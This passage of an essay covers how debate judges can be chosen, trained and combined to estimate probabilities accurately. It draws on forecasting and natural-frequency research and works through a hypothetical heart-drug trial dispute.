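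Another method shows possible outcomes one after another. For a 70% forecast, the drug would work in about seven of every ten frames. People judge trends better from such animations than from error bars, but Joslyn and Savelli note that researchers have tested few such proposed remedies in a way that could detect whether people overlook the uncertainty. Individual outcomes can also mislead people. When a map shows a sample of possible hurricane paths, people expect more damage if one happens to cross their location. If organisers use simulated outcomes in a debate, a computer should choose them at random, because a debater would pick the most persuasive.

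Research on weather forecasts also supports keeping numerical probabilities. Joslyn and Savelli report that these help people make better decisions and trust forecasts more, with or without a college education. Numerical probabilities also reduce the loss of trust after an error or a false alarm, so they might make judges less inclined to dismiss a good debater after one unlikely outcome.

### Choosing and training the judge

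More numerate people do better on problems like the drug example, whether the problem uses probabilities or natural frequencies. But even they did little better than chance at choosing between Yeung's two analysts. It would make sense for organisers to reject the weakest candidates with a numeracy test, then choose among the rest with practice debates, which would show whether a candidate can resist a good advocate.

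The evidence for training is stronger, at least for textbook problems. In one study that Fenwick and colleagues review, some people learned to put probabilities into Bayes's rule and others learned to draw grids or trees of natural frequencies. Nearly everyone had failed before the training. Afterwards, about 60% of answers were correct in the first group and 75–90% in the second. Five weeks later, the first group had fallen to about 20%, while the second had kept its gains. However, when the researchers paid people for remembering the rule, accuracy stayed at about 70%, and some of the people paid said they had practised.

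A one-hour class for medical students produced smaller but useful gains. Two months later, 47% of those taught natural frequencies solved a problem correctly, compared with 16% of those taught the formula. Students who already know the formula often do as well or better with it, so organisers needn't teach frequency trees to judges who are statisticians.

Welton Chang and colleagues reported in 2016 that less than an hour of training improved Brier scores by 6–11% in forecasting tournaments on world politics that the American intelligence community sponsored. Those forecasters could look for their own evidence, whereas a debate judge depends on two advocates, so training for judges would also have to cover selective evidence and repeated sources.

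Judges should probably practise giving probabilities, not just read about them, because people may learn things from practice that they don't learn from explanations. People made fewer mistakes with the temperature bracket after they had used it once, but having an experimenter read the key aloud didn't help.

Scoring that practice against real outcomes requires many questions. Wintle, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, had each participant answer 25 questions because Brier scores are unstable with fewer than 20. Even 25 questions can favor the wrong judge. Suppose 25 independent events each have a 70% chance, and one judge always says 70% while another always says 90%. The first judge gets the better total score only if at least six events fail to happen, which has about an 81% chance. There is about a 10% chance of a tie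 and a 9% chance that the exaggerating judge wins.

Practice questions with a known probability avoid this problem. In the earlier example of a bag with 70 red balls out of 100, a judge who says 90% after hearing two advocates is wrong by 20 points, and the organisers can tell the judge immediately. This feedback would teach a judge to stop at 70%. Nobody in the studies above tried it with debates, so this is an extrapolation.

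### Several judges who don't know the outcome

Averaging several judges' estimates reduces errors that differ from judge to judge. If the judges' errors are independent and each has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the error in the average of five estimates has a standard deviation of 15/√5, or about 6.7 points.

Wintle and colleagues used the procedure closest to a debate of any in this section. Five groups of five people estimated the chance that each of 25 research findings would hold up in a repeat study. Each person first read about the finding alone and gave a lowest, a highest and a best estimate. The group then saw everyone's anonymous estimates and reasons, questioned them, and discussed the evidence. Each person then gave a new estimate in private, and the researchers combined these estimates mathematically. Nobody had to agree with the group or defend an assigned side.

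The participants were on the correct side of 50% for 84% of the findings. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show whether their 70% forecasts came true 70% of the time. The measure can also make a group look more skilled than it is. In an earlier study of economics experiments, forecasts were on the correct side for 61% of the findings, but 61% of the findings held up, so someone who predicted that every finding would hold up would have done equally well.

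Averaging judges' estimates doesn't remove an error they all share. When experts forecast repeats of five cancer studies, 73% of their forecasts favoured success, but none of the five succeeded by the usual standard of statistical significance. Organisers could cancel a shared error caused by reading order by having half of the judges read the chance of success first and the other half the chance of failure. If the order shifts the two halves' estimates equally in opposite directions, averaging removes the effect. But varying the order won't help if all the judges believe the same misleading story.

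Judges who grade arguments after the event should not know how it turned out. Hiding the outcome prevents outcome bias in their grades. It also discards some fair evidence about the debaters, but organisers can recover that evidence by having a computer score the forecasts separately over many questions.

### One dispute in two versions

In a hypothetical debate, A gives a new heart drug a 70% chance of success in its phase 3 trial, and B gives it 90%. The right answer is 70%. As in the earlier example, the evidence is a 60% base rate and a strong early result.

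In the free-text version, B opens with "This drug is very likely to work, and I put the chance at 90%". B explains how the drug calms inflammation in the arteries, then cites a journal article, a conference talk, a company filing and a review, all reporting strong early results. A replies, "There is a real possibility of failure. Drugs in this field often disappoint, and those reports overlap. I would say 70%". B answers that A hasn't disputed any of the results and that even A expects the drug to work. The judge has heard both debaters say the drug will probably work, and B support that with a clear story and four pieces of evidence, and reports 90%.

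In the redesigned version, the debaters first agree to predict whether this trial will show a statistically significant reduction in heart attacks. A states a 70% chance that it will and a 30% chance that it won't, and B states 90% and 10%. Both add that they expect about 15% fewer heart attacks if the drug works, so the judge won't mistake B's higher probability for a larger benefit.

B then has to show the calculation. Of 1,000 comparable drugs, 600 succeed and 400 fail. A strong early result is seen in 300 of the successes and 128 of the failures. B treats the other three reports as separate clues of equal strength, so the counts fall to 150 and 41, then 75 and 13, then about 38 and 4, which gives B's 90%.

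A asks, "If the conference talk describes the same trial as the article, how many of the 300 successes and 128 failures would also have a good talk?" B has to answer that nearly all would. The same is true of the filing and the review, so the count stays at 300 successes out of 428, or 70%. If B could show that one report came from a separate trial, the count would be 150 out of 191, and the judge should raise the estimate to 79%.

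Five trained judges read the exchange and privately answer 65%, 70%, 70%, 75% and 85%. Their average, 73%, adds 0.03² = 0.0009 to the expected Brier score, compared with 0.2² = 0.04 for the judge who said 90%. These judges' answers are also invented. The table shows how much evidence there is for each change.

| Change | Error it addresses | Direct evidence | What is extrapolated |
|---|---|---|---|
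| State both probabilities | Taking the percentage as a share of time or area | Fewer errors with rain forecasts | That it helps with yes-or-no readings and the congruency effect |
| Name the event and comparison group | Debaters discussing different things | Little or no gain with rain forecasts | That it exposes false disagreements |
| Give the size of the benefit separately | Taking a high chance as a large effect | Election and marble studies | That it works for drug trials |
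| Show the working as counts | Ignoring the base rate | Correct answers rose from 4% to 24% in textbook problems | That it helps when debaters dispute the counts |
| Ask whether the same cases had each clue | Counting one source several times | None | All of it |
| Train judges with natural frequencies | Combining evidence wrongly | Gains lasted weeks or months in textbook problems | That judges use the training against skilled advocates |
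| Average private estimates | Errors that differ between judges | Groups forecasting repeat studies | That it works when both advocates want to win |
| Hide the outcome from graders | Outcome bias | Knowing the outcome changes people's grades | The size of the benefit in debates |

Researchers could test the two versions without waiting for any drug trial by inventing cases with a known target and randomly assigning each judge to one version. If individual estimates have a standard deviation of 15 points, about 140 judges per version would give an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference between the average estimates.
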